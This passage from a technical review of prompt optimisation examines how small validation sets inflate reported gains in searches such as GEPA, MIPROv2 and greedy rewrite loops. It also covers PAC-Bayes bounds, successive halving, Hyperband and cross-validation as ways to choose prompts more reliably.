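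The gap probably has two causes. The bound has to hold even for a search built to exploit every comparison, whereas a proposer that hasn't been shown the validation items can't write prompts to suit them. The union bound also counts each of the 95 trillion prompts as a separate chance to be wrong, but real rewrites of one prompt mostly lead to the same mistakes, so there are far fewer separate chances.

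### Prompts that a language model finds likely

The union bound treats every prompt on the list equally, but a search is much more likely to return an ordinary English instruction than a string of random words. PAC-Bayes bounds make use of this (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). In a simple version, every possible prompt h gets a weight P(h) before anyone looks at the validation items, and the weights add up to at most 1. The error for prompt h is then at most

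$$\varepsilon(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(1/P(h)\right) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With K prompts of equal weight, this is the earlier union bound. The advantage comes from giving more weight to prompts the search is likely to find. A language model can supply the weights because it assigns a probability to any text. The bound covers every possible prompt at once, so it holds however adaptive the search is.

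Akinwande and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to write prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025), the resulting bounds were often within a few points of the true test error, but only on tasks with plenty of data, such as ImageNet. To get useful bounds from less data, Madras and colleagues gave the language model some context before using it to estimate how likely a prompt was. One version of the context was a short statement that the prompt was for detecting hate speech.

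They tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on ETHOS, a set of online comments labelled as hate speech or not. Some of their searches minimised the bound instead of the error on the scored comments. The table shows three of the prompts, all with the hate-speech context. The bounds hold with 90% confidence and are recalculated as if every prompt had been scored on 160 comments, the number given in the paper.

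| Prompt | Error on scored comments | Test error | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" (search minimised the bound) | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| A 30-word definition (search maximised accuracy) | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" (handwritten) | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

The language model gave "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about 1 in 36 million. For the bound, choosing it is like choosing from a fixed list of 36 million prompts. The 30-word definition had a probability of about 1 in 10^36. It did best on the scored comments but made more errors than the four-word question on the test comments.

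The upper bound of 46.8% is only slightly below the 50% error of a coin flip, and far above the prompt's actual test error of 11.2%. So Madras and colleagues have shown that a guarantee is possible from so little data, but not one that would help anyone decide whether to use the prompt. The comparison between the short and long prompts also uses only one dataset.

The idea behind the bound still plausibly helps explain why prompts overfit less than the worst case. A short general instruction has little room to encode a separate answer for each of 100 messages, as the majority-vote attack requires. A prompt that did so would be long and very unlikely as English. This protection weakens quickly as the validation set shrinks. With 16 items, the simple bound for "Is this hate speech?" is about 81 points, because even a plain sentence can easily fit 16 messages by chance.

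### Test sets that thousands of models shared

Machine-learning researchers worried about adaptive reuse long before automated prompt search. For years, they had compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, building each new model on earlier ones that had scored well. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and those with the best original scores didn't lose more than the others. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most accuracy. They concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

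Another 2019 study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set, but final rankings were based on a separate private set. Public and private scores mostly agreed, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

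These results are reassuring for large test sets, and the most popular Kaggle competitions had thousands to hundreds of thousands of public test items. On a yes-or-no task with 50,000 items, even the majority-vote attack would gain only about 3 points from 1,000 random labellings. With 16 items, a majority vote of 20 random labellings would score about 75%.

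## How large the gap is in current prompt optimisers

Researchers measure the gap either as inflation, the amount by which a prompt's validation score exceeds its held-out score, or as overstatement, the part of its measured gain over the seed prompt that disappears on held-out items. The two can differ a lot when the validation set is small, because 16 items may happen to be easy or hard for the seed prompt too. If the seed prompt's validation score is 10 points too high and the final prompt's is 25 points too high, the inflation is 25 points but the overstatement is 15.

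### Greedy loops with 16 to 256 items

Hu and Tang made the cleanest measurements in their confirmatory runs. They ran the greedy loop eight times for each setting and checked the final prompts on 600 held-out items. The table shows the average inflation of the final prompt, in points.

| Model and task | 16 validation items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
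| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Hu and Tang had predicted in writing, before the first run, that this inflation would fall as the validation set grew. Between 16 and 256 items it fell by about 15 points in three settings, and each drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On Banking77 it fell by 10.5 points and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

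These are averages, and the standard errors imply that single runs with 16 items typically landed 7 to 13 points above or below their setting's average. The validation score from one such run might therefore be nearly accurate, while another run's is 30 points too high.

The validation and held-out items were random draws from the same pool, so neither set was harder on average. The failures given to the proposer came from separate items, so it couldn't write rules for the validation set. The remaining explanation for the gap is lucky scores, which built up as the loop reused the same validation items.

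On GSM8K, some of that luck came from the model, whose answers can change between runs of the same prompt. The loop scored each prompt on each item only once and stored the result, so a prompt that got a lucky answer kept the score. This may partly explain why GSM8K had the largest gap.

Using a better proposer didn't reduce the inflation. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts for the smallest model, inflation with 16 validation items was 22.3 points on TREC, 13.7 on Banking77 and 21.0 on GSM8K, averaged over five runs each. With 256 items, it was between −0.8 and 4.3 points.

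### When the starting prompt is already good

A one-line seed prompt is easy to improve, so at least some of the reported gain is usually real. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own one-line prompts, the first round produced essentially all of the final gain, and later rounds added nothing on average. Tuning a prompt that already works is comparable to those later rounds.

Hu and Tang studied that case by restarting the loop from two prompts that earlier runs had produced. One had 63.5% held-out accuracy on TREC, and the other was the Banking77 prompt described above. The table gives the average gains from the four runs they had planned for each setting.

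| Task | Validation items | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 items, the loop's log showed a healthy improvement on both tasks when there had been none.

Hu and Tang added four more runs per setting after seeing these results. Over all eight runs, the reported gains with 16 validation items were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. On TREC, the overstatement fell from 16.3 points with 16 items to 1.4 with 256. On Banking77, it fell from 11.5 to 1.5.

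The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. The planned measure was inflation, which didn't fall significantly on either task in the first four runs (p = 0.12 and 0.69). Overstatement shows the effect more clearly because it subtracts any luck in the starting prompt's score, but Hu and Tang chose that measure later and call the combined p-values exploratory. The pattern matches the pre-registered runs, which makes it more credible.

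### GEPA and MIPROv2

The greedy loop is a research tool, so it matters whether published optimisers show the same gap. Hu and Tang ran GEPA five times for each combination of task and validation-set size, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the task and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the prompts. In the first comparison, every run stopped at 1,000 scored answers ("metric calls" in GEPA).

| Task | Validation items | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
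|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC with 16 items, GEPA produced a large real gain, but the apparent gain was twice as large. On Banking77, the apparent gain was about as large as the real gain on TREC, but almost none of it was real.

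The choice of validation items shifted the seed prompt's score in opposite directions on the two tasks. On TREC, the winning prompts scored 14.1 points too high and the seed prompt scored 5.5 points too low, so the improvement was overstated by 19.6 points. On Banking77, the winning prompts scored 24.6 points too high, but the seed prompt also scored about 7 points too high, so the improvement was overstated by about 18 points. Five sets of 16 items can easily be 5 to 7 points too hard or too easy on average.

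When Hu and Tang repeated the 16-item runs with the same validation sets and budget, the winning prompts' validation scores were inflated by 19.8 points on TREC and 23.1 on Banking77. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual searches, though repeating the runs on new validation sets would have been a stronger test.

They also started GEPA from its own best prompts, which were 755 words long for TREC and 2,151 for Banking77. With 16 items, the reported gain was a further 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

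These figures concern the validation scores GEPA uses to choose a prompt. Someone who runs GEPA and reads only its log sees these inflated scores. Agrawal and colleagues reported accuracy on separate test items, so the figures are not evidence that GEPA's published results are inflated.

MIPROv2 had a smaller gap. Over five runs per setting with 16 validation items, it reported a gain of 11.2 points on TREC when the real gain was 5.8. On Banking77 it reported a gain of 5.0 points, but its prompts were 1.6 points worse than the seed. With 256 items, the reported and real gains were 12.1 and 11.4 points on TREC, and 2.5 and 0.1 points on Banking77.

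The difference probably has two causes. MIPROv2 chose from a fixed pool of 16 instructions, while GEPA's pool grew to 91 prompts on average in the longer 16-item runs. MIPROv2 also returned the seed prompt in three of its ten runs with 16 items, because six to nine candidates tied for the best score and it kept the first. Those three runs had no reported or actual gain, so they lowered the average overstatement.

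### A research agent scored on 24 tasks

The experiments above used small open models and questions with one right answer. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* covers a more elaborate system, in which GPT-5.4 searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. GEPA rewrote the system's two prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the proposer. Language models graded each report on whether its answer was right and whether its sources supported its claims.

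The table shows the gains in three runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 11.2 |

All three prompts were real improvements, but the validation set overstated the gains by 3 to 16 points.

Memorisation probably does not explain why the first run's winning prompt gained far more on validation tasks than on held-out tasks. Nearly half of the prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. But when the researchers scored it on the 24 training questions it had been written from, it gained 9.0 points, about the same as on held-out tasks. The training and validation tasks also shared no topics, so answers to training questions had little chance of raising the validation score.

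A biased grader wouldn't explain the gap either, since the same grader scored both sets. An inconsistent grader could, because a prompt might be selected after getting a few high marks by chance. The paper attributes the gap to selection on few tasks combined with this kind of noise. But in a side experiment with two runs per version and 120 held-out tasks, the gap was 4.9 points when three judgements per report were averaged, and 4.3 with a single judgement. Two runs are too few to rule out grading noise, but they give no sign that it was the main cause.

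The small number of tasks may be enough to explain the three overstatements. Based on the held-out results, the measured gain of a fixed prompt has a standard error of about 6.5 points on 24 tasks. The overstatements range from about 0.5 to 2.5 standard errors, which isn't surprising for the best of several candidates. The 24 tasks also came from only 12 topics. If tasks on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, the set contains less information than 24 independent tasks would, and the true standard error is larger.

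In one version of the same side experiment, GEPA's proposer received a single overall score instead of separate comments on links, relevance and factual support. The resulting prompts gained 4.0 points on validation but lost 2.1 on the held-out tasks. The proposer had less feedback to learn from, so there was probably less real improvement to select for on the validation set. This explanation is tentative because there were only two runs.

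*SPLICE* is a useful comparison because its proposer never sees the validation items, so it can't copy them. The SST-5 search described earlier gained 5.9 points on validation but only 0.1 on test, and more than a third of that difference came from the seed prompt's low validation score. One search can't show how often SPLICE produces such a gap.

### A gap that selection may not explain

The average gap was smaller in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. Its optimiser used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks, including maths competitions, legal questions and instruction following. Each setting was run once, with at most three new prompts per run. Validation sets had 14 to 32 items, and test sets had 30 to 66.

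Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. About a third of the validation gain did not carry over to new items. Most of the loss came from runs outside MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The ten MMLU runs gained 2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on test, while the other seven gained 15.0 and 8.9.

Eight of the runs returned the last prompt they generated, whatever its validation score, so the winner's curse cannot explain any gap in those runs. The study's results for each benchmark allow a comparison with the runs that returned the prompt with the highest validation score.

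| How the run chose its prompt | Runs | Average validation gain (points) | Average test gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt written | 8 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Best validation score | 9 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

If selection had caused the gap, the runs that selected should have had the larger one. They had the smaller one.

A more likely cause is that the optimiser showed GPT-5 some of the validation items and their answers. Revisions that GPT-5 writes after seeing those answers can raise the validation score even if nobody selects among them.

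The comparison is far from decisive. All eight runs that returned the last prompt used GPT-4o-mini, whereas eight of the other nine used GPT-4.1 Mini, so the difference could be due to the models. It could also be due to chance, because each run had so few items. The study is still a reason not to attribute every gap to selection noise, especially if the proposer has seen the validation items.

### Gains that held up

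Some validation gains carry over almost in full. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports two GEPA searches that each used 100 validation items but had different results.

On HotpotQA, GEPA scored nine candidates on the full validation set and gained 1.3 points there. Its test score fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that if all nine candidates had been equally good, luck alone would typically have made the best one appear to gain 2.6 points. The 1.3-point gain was therefore not evidence of improvement.

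On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA scored only three candidates on the full set. Luck alone would have produced a median gain of 1.9 points, with a 5% chance of a gain above 4.9. GEPA gained more than 4.9 points, and the improvement carried over to held-out problems, where the study's combined score rose by 4.4 points (p = 0.0019).

However, an edit that passes a selection check can still lower test scores. In the same study, a search accepted an edit that raised the score by 0.8 points on the selection items but lowered it by 6.2 points on test items.

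Test gains can also exceed validation gains. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 14.3 points on validation and 23.8 on test on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark. On PUPA, which tests whether a model removes private details from a request, it gained 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on test. These gains are too large to attribute to luck, but they don't show that the validation scores were unbiased. The IFBench run had only 14 validation items and 42 test items, so both of its gains could easily be off by 10 points.

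A held-out gain can itself be due to chance if researchers test several prompts and highlight the best. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used GEPA-style rewriting on a panel of three language-model agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. One rewrite raised accuracy on 120 held-out items by 5.83 percentage points, or seven items. But Ji tested seven alternatives, and the gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A replication found a gain of 5.00 points, which is better evidence than the original result that the rewrite helped.

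### What predicts a large gap

The size of the validation set has the clearest effect on inflation. Averaged over the four settings in the confirmatory runs, inflation was 16.7 points with 16 items, 7.7 with 64 and 2.6 with 256. The winner's curse formula predicts that quadrupling the number of items halves the bias while noise is much larger than the real differences between prompts, and cuts it to a quarter once real differences dominate. Inflation fell by a factor of 2.2 from 16 to 64 items and 3.0 from 64 to 256, which is between these two limits. The formula covers one round on fresh items, so it can explain the shape of this decline better than its exact size.

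Adding candidates also widens the gap, but more slowly than shrinking the validation set does. The two effects are hard to separate in GEPA runs, because a smaller validation set leaves more of the budget for new prompts. At 2,250 calls, GEPA's pool held 91 prompts when the validation set had 16 items, but only 9 when it had 256. According to the formula, going from 9 candidates to 91 multiplies the bias by about 1.7, while going from 256 items to 16 multiplies it by between 4 and 16.

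A better comparison uses the same GEPA runs at three points in the search, with the same validation items throughout. The table shows the average overstatement at each point.

| Task and validation items | After 1,000 calls | After 2,250 calls | After 4,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 64 items | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| TREC, 256 items | −3.0 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| Banking77, 64 items | 5.1 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
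| Banking77, 256 items | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The overstatement grew in every row. Each figure averages only five runs and has an error of up to several points, but one would expect an increase because a longer search on the same items gives lucky gains more chances to accumulate.

When less real improvement is available, a smaller share of the reported gain is real, but the size of the overstatement may barely change. On TREC with 16 items, GEPA's longer runs from the one-line prompt reported a gain of 45.0 points when the real gain was 18.5. Starting from its own best prompt, GEPA reported a gain of 25.0 points when the real gain was 1.6. The overstatement was similar, at 26.5 and 23.4 points, but the real share of the gain fell from 41% to 6%. A small validation set is therefore most misleading when the search starts from a prompt that people have already tuned, because the search can still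 find lucky scores after it has run out of real improvements.

The gap is smaller on tasks that the model has almost solved, because no score can exceed 100%. Qwen3.5-4B already got about 95% of GSM8K problems right when GEPA started. With 16 validation items, the scores of GEPA's winning prompts were inflated by 3.6 points on GSM8K, compared with 14.1 on TREC and 24.6 on Banking77.

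## Larger validation sets and better use of a fixed budget

A larger validation set could make the gain reported by a prompt search more accurate, and it could help the search return a better prompt. The evidence for the first effect is strong. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops, the winning score was about 17 points too high with 16 validation items and about 3 points too high with 256. Whether the prompt also improves depends on the task and on what the search gives up to evaluate the extra items.

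### Does the search find a better prompt?

The confirmatory runs are a good test because the proposer received the same material whatever the size of the validation set. The table shows the average held-out gain over the seed prompt, in points. It also includes results for MIPROv2, which Hu and Tang ran only with 16 and 256 items.

| Search and task | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
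| Greedy loop, Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| Greedy loop, Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Greedy loop, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |
| Greedy loop, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 5.8 | – | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | −1.6 | – | 0.1 |

On TREC, increasing the validation set from 16 items to 256 improved the final prompt by 10.5 points for the smaller model (p = 0.010) and 6.4 for the larger one (p < 0.001). For the larger model, nearly all of that improvement came from the first 64 items. MIPROv2 gained 5.6 points more with 256 items than with 16, and it did better with the larger set in all five pairs of runs. Both versions of MIPROv2 chose from the same proposed instructions, so this improvement came from better scoring.

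On GSM8K, the difference across eight pairs of runs was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. This is not a detectable rise, but the 95% interval of about −4 to 7 points is too wide to rule out a useful one.

More accurate scores help only if the proposer has written a prompt better than the incumbent. On Banking77, only 4% of the smallest model's later rewrites were better, so there were few improvements to identify with a larger validation set. In the replayed single decisions with 128 items, the greedy rule gained 0.5 points per decision. A rule that could look up the held-out results would have gained about 1.6 points, which is a rough ceiling on the gain from better selection.

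A small validation set can also be enough if the improvement is very large. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own one-line prompts, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, whatever the size of the set. Its first rewrites improved TREC accuracy by 26 points on average, which is easy to detect even with 16 questions.

Results with the same model weakly suggest that validation set size matters more when the starting prompt is already good. Over eight runs from a good prompt, loops with 256 items gained 4.6 points on TREC and 2.0 on Banking77, while loops with 16 items gained essentially nothing. But neither batch of four runs showed a significant difference on either task.

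All these improvements required many more model calls. Evaluating a prompt on 256 items instead of 16 takes 16 times as many calls, so MIPROv2's 24 trials take 6,144 calls instead of 384.

### How many items a comparison needs

The right size depends on how small a difference the search needs to detect. If v is the per-item variance of the difference between two prompts, a measured gain on n items has a standard error of √(v/n). Setting the true difference Δ equal to two standard errors gives

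$$n = \frac{4v}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a 3-point gain and a variance of 0.1, this is 0.4/0.0009, or about 440 items. The table repeats the calculation for other differences and for a variance of 0.2, the top of the range Hu and Tang measured.

| True difference (points) | Items needed, v = 0.1 | Items needed, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 160 | 320 |
| 3 | 440 | 890 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
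| 1 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Before choosing a validation set size, the bank can estimate v by running two typical prompts on a few dozen messages and taking the share of messages that exactly one prompt gets right.

If the true gap between two prompts is two standard errors, the better prompt will score higher about 98% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 870 items instead of 440. A search with many candidates also needs more items than a comparison of two.

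However, a search doesn't have to get every comparison right. If two prompts differ by 1 point, choosing the worse one lowers the score by 1 point, and few people would label 4,000 messages to avoid that.

### More items or more candidates

The comparisons above gave the larger validation set a bigger budget, whereas GEPA's runs kept the number of calls fixed. The table gives the results after 2,250 calls for runs that started from the one-line seed prompt.

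| Validation items | Prompts in the pool | Held-out gain, TREC (points) | Held-out gain, Banking77 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91 | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| 64 | 32 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 9 | 19.0 | 0.8 |

The larger set produced no detectable improvement on either task. On Banking77 the smallest set did better, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). GEPA chose prompts better with 256 items than with 16, but from a smaller pool.

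The formula for the winner's curse shows why these can give similar results. The winner's real lead over the average candidate is κ_K s²/√(s² + v_cc/n), where s is the spread in the candidates' true accuracy and v_cc/n is the variance of the noise specific to each one. The lead grows with more candidates, which raise κ_K, and with more items, which reduce the noise. The next table shows four ways to divide 2,000 calls, with v_cc at 0.05.

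| Items per candidate | Candidates | Real lead if s is 2.5 points | Real lead if s is 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 125 | 2.6 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 31 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| 256 | 8 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

If the candidates are similar, 64 or 256 items work better than 16. If they differ a lot, even a few items can be enough to identify a good one, so it is better to try more candidates. In both columns, 64 items per candidate is close to the best choice, and the exact number matters little.

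The formula is only a rough guide to GEPA because it assumes that all candidates come from the same distribution, while GEPA writes new prompts from its earlier winners. It also counts only scoring calls. Each 16-item run requested about 107 revisions from the proposer, while each 256-item run requested ten or fewer. If the proposer is a large, expensive model, equal numbers of scoring calls don't mean equal costs.

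GEPA with 16 validation items had often generated a better prompt than the one it returned. After 1,000 calls on TREC, Hu and Tang scored about a dozen prompts from each run on the held-out items. In the 16-item runs, the best of these was on average 4.9 points more accurate than the returned prompt, compared with 0.2 points in the 256-item runs. Some of the 4.9 points is luck, because they used the same held-out items to pick the best prompt and to measure its accuracy. But they scored only about a quarter of the prompts from the 16-item runs, so there may have been better ones among the rest. A search could try to find such prompts by testing many candidates on a few items and then testing only the promising ones on more items.

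### Successive halving

*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which lever to pull next. Here each prompt is a machine, and each pull runs that prompt on one item.

Most bandit methods are designed to maximise total reward during learning, so they keep returning to options that seem to do well. The goal of prompt search is only to find the best prompt, regardless of how many answers are right during testing. This is called best-arm identification. Shi and colleagues argue that earlier prompt optimisers wasted calls by using bandit methods designed to maximise total reward.

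Successive halving is one of the methods they recommend instead. Suppose the bank has 16 prompts and can afford 640 calls. Testing them all equally would give each prompt 40 messages. Successive halving divides the calls into four equal rounds and drops the lower-scoring half of the prompts after each round:

| Round | Prompts still in the search | Items per prompt | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
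| 2 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 160 |

The last two prompts are compared on 80 messages, twice as many as if every prompt had been tested equally, and the search has used few calls on the weakest prompts.

Suppose one prompt is 5 points better than the other 15, which are all equally good, and any two prompts disagree on about 10% of messages. If each round uses new messages, successive halving has about a 50% chance of returning the best prompt under a normal approximation, compared with 39% for equal testing and 6% for a random pick. About half of the failures under successive halving happen in the first round, where 10 messages are often too few to show a 5-point lead.

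Shi and colleagues call their framework TRIPLE and the version with successive halving TRIPLE-SH. Another version can drop a prompt after any call instead of waiting for the end of a round. They report that these two versions beat comparable selection methods by 3% to 16% on average on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

When there are more candidate prompts than model calls in the budget, some prompts can't be tested on even one item. For large pools, TRIPLE therefore uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to predict a prompt's accuracy from the scores of similar prompts.

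### Hyperband

Successive halving requires choosing at the start whether to test many prompts on a few items each or fewer prompts on more items. The better choice depends on how much the prompts differ, which is unknown at that point. Hyperband, a method from hyperparameter tuning, avoids relying on a single choice by running successive halving several times with different initial numbers of prompts and items per prompt. Each run is called a bracket.

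Schneider and colleagues give an example with 80 validation items and a minimum of 10 items per prompt:

| Bracket | Prompts tested on 10 items | On 20 items | On 40 items | On all 80 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 4 |

The first bracket starts with eight prompts on 10 items, keeps the best four and tests them on 10 more, and so on until one prompt has a score on all 80. The last bracket tests four prompts on all 80 items. If the search reuses each answer in later rounds, the whole schedule takes 980 calls for 22 prompts, compared with 1,760 for scoring all 22 on every item.

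The search should choose its final prompt only from those scored on all 80 items. Schneider and colleagues tested the alternative by letting Hyperband return the prompt with the lowest error at any stage. The search soon stopped improving, because later prompts with more reliable scores couldn't beat an early prompt's lucky score.

They also found that reusing the earlier items and adding new ones worked much better than drawing a new sample in each round, because the stored answers save calls. Testing all prompts in a round on the same items was slightly better than giving each prompt its own set, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

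### A comparison on ten tasks

HbBoPs, the search method of Schneider and colleagues, combines Hyperband with a statistical model. It uses the scores so far to predict which untested prompt is most likely to beat the current best, whereas ordinary Hyperband draws prompts at random.

They compared it with eight other methods on ten tasks, including GSM8K, science exam questions and simple word puzzles. Each task had a pool of 250 prompts, and each method could make as many calls as it takes to score 25 prompts on the full validation set. They repeated every search 30 times with each of three models that are now old: Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

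The table shows the average normalised test error, on a scale where 0 is the best prompt in the pool and 1 is the worst.

| Method | How it spends its calls | Normalised test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | All items for every prompt it tries | 0.214 |
| MIPROv2 | All items for every prompt it tries | 0.198 |
| EASE | All items for every prompt it tries | 0.195 |
| Best standard Bayesian optimisation | All items for every prompt it tries | 0.185 |
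| TRIPLE-SH | Few items first, more for survivors | 0.159 |
| TRIPLE-GSE (uses embeddings) | Few items first, more for survivors | 0.158 |
| HbBoPs | Few items first, more for survivors | 0.150 |

The three methods that drop weak prompts early did best. They did not differ significantly from one another on the test items, so the evidence supports early dropping in general more than HbBoPs in particular.

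HbBoPs had a clearer advantage with fewer calls. After a quarter of the budget, its normalised test error was 0.190, which was 24% lower than TRIPLE-SH's at the same point and lower than random search's with the full budget. TRIPLE-SH starts by testing all 250 prompts, whereas HbBoPs can skip most of them.

Better use of calls can't remove the error caused by the validation set itself. With the full budget, HbBoPs had a normalised error of 0.029 on the validation items, so it had nearly found the prompt with the best validation score, but its test error was 0.150. The gap was widest when Mistral 7B had to negate a sentence, where the error was 0.012 on validation and 0.462 on test. Part of this gap is an artefact of the scale, because eight of the ten tasks had only 100 test items, and the "best" prompt on 100 items is partly lucky too. The rest would remain even if the search could score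 all 250 prompts on every validation item.

### Dropping a good prompt too early

The main danger of these methods is the first cut. Successive halving gives each prompt a starting allowance of

$$b = \frac{B}{K\log_2 K}$$

items, where B is the total number of calls and K the number of prompts. On the science exam task, which had 291 validation items, this formula gives each of the 250 prompts fewer than four questions before half of them are gone.

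TRIPLE-SH's results on that task varied greatly between models. With Mistral 7B, it had a normalised validation error of 0.024, compared with 0.329 for random search. With Claude 3 Haiku, it had 0.109, about twice random search's 0.053. A plausible reason is that the prompts differed more in quality for Mistral, so a few questions were enough to find the bad ones, while for Claude the first round of elimination was close to random. Schneider and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

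HbBoPs did better than TRIPLE-SH with Claude (0.040) and worse with Mistral (0.107). The worse result comes from Hyperband's later brackets, which protect good prompts from being cut early but use calls on full evaluations that an easy task doesn't need.

### Cross-validation with very few examples

Allocating model calls better doesn't help much if the limit is the number of labelled items. Cross-validation is meant to get more from the same labels by using each item both as a worked example and as a test. With five labelled items, four go in the prompt as worked examples and the model answers the fifth. This repeats until each item has been the test once, and the prompt's score is the average over the five tests.

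Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested this with nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. The models completed facts such as where Dante was born. For each of 41 kinds of fact, the researchers had about 12 ways of phrasing the prompt and five labelled items. They scored each prompt by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, because counting right answers among five would have produced many ties. They averaged over all 120 orders of the five items.

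The prompts that cross-validation chose were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its held-out accuracy, so its lead probably includes some luck, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to cross-validation.

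For most model sizes, cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of choosing a better prompt than the average one, and in about 27% of cases it lowered accuracy by around 13%. Perez and colleagues tried penalising prompts whose scores varied a lot across the five items and their orders, but this didn't prevent bad choices.

These are old models, and current ones may be less sensitive to phrasing. But the statistical limit is the same, because reusing five items in different roles still leaves only five labels. Cross-validation worked better in the hyperparameter study by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, where repeated splits reduced the odds of overtuning, but the study's smallest datasets had 500 observations. Cross-validation also helps less when a search varies only the instruction. If no labelled item appears in the prompt or goes to the proposer, the search can already score every candidate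 on all the labelled items.

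## Novelty and diversity rewards

A novelty reward changes which prompts a search tries by giving a bonus to candidates that differ from earlier ones. It might help a search with a small validation set, because the best prompt is easier to find when the candidates really differ in quality. But unlike testing on more items, it doesn't make any single prompt's score more reliable.

### Novelty search

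Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley described in 2011, is the purest form of novelty reward because it ignores the score altogether. Candidates survive only by behaving differently from those the search has already seen. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) explains the method with a simulated robot in a maze, where each candidate is a small neural network that steers the robot.

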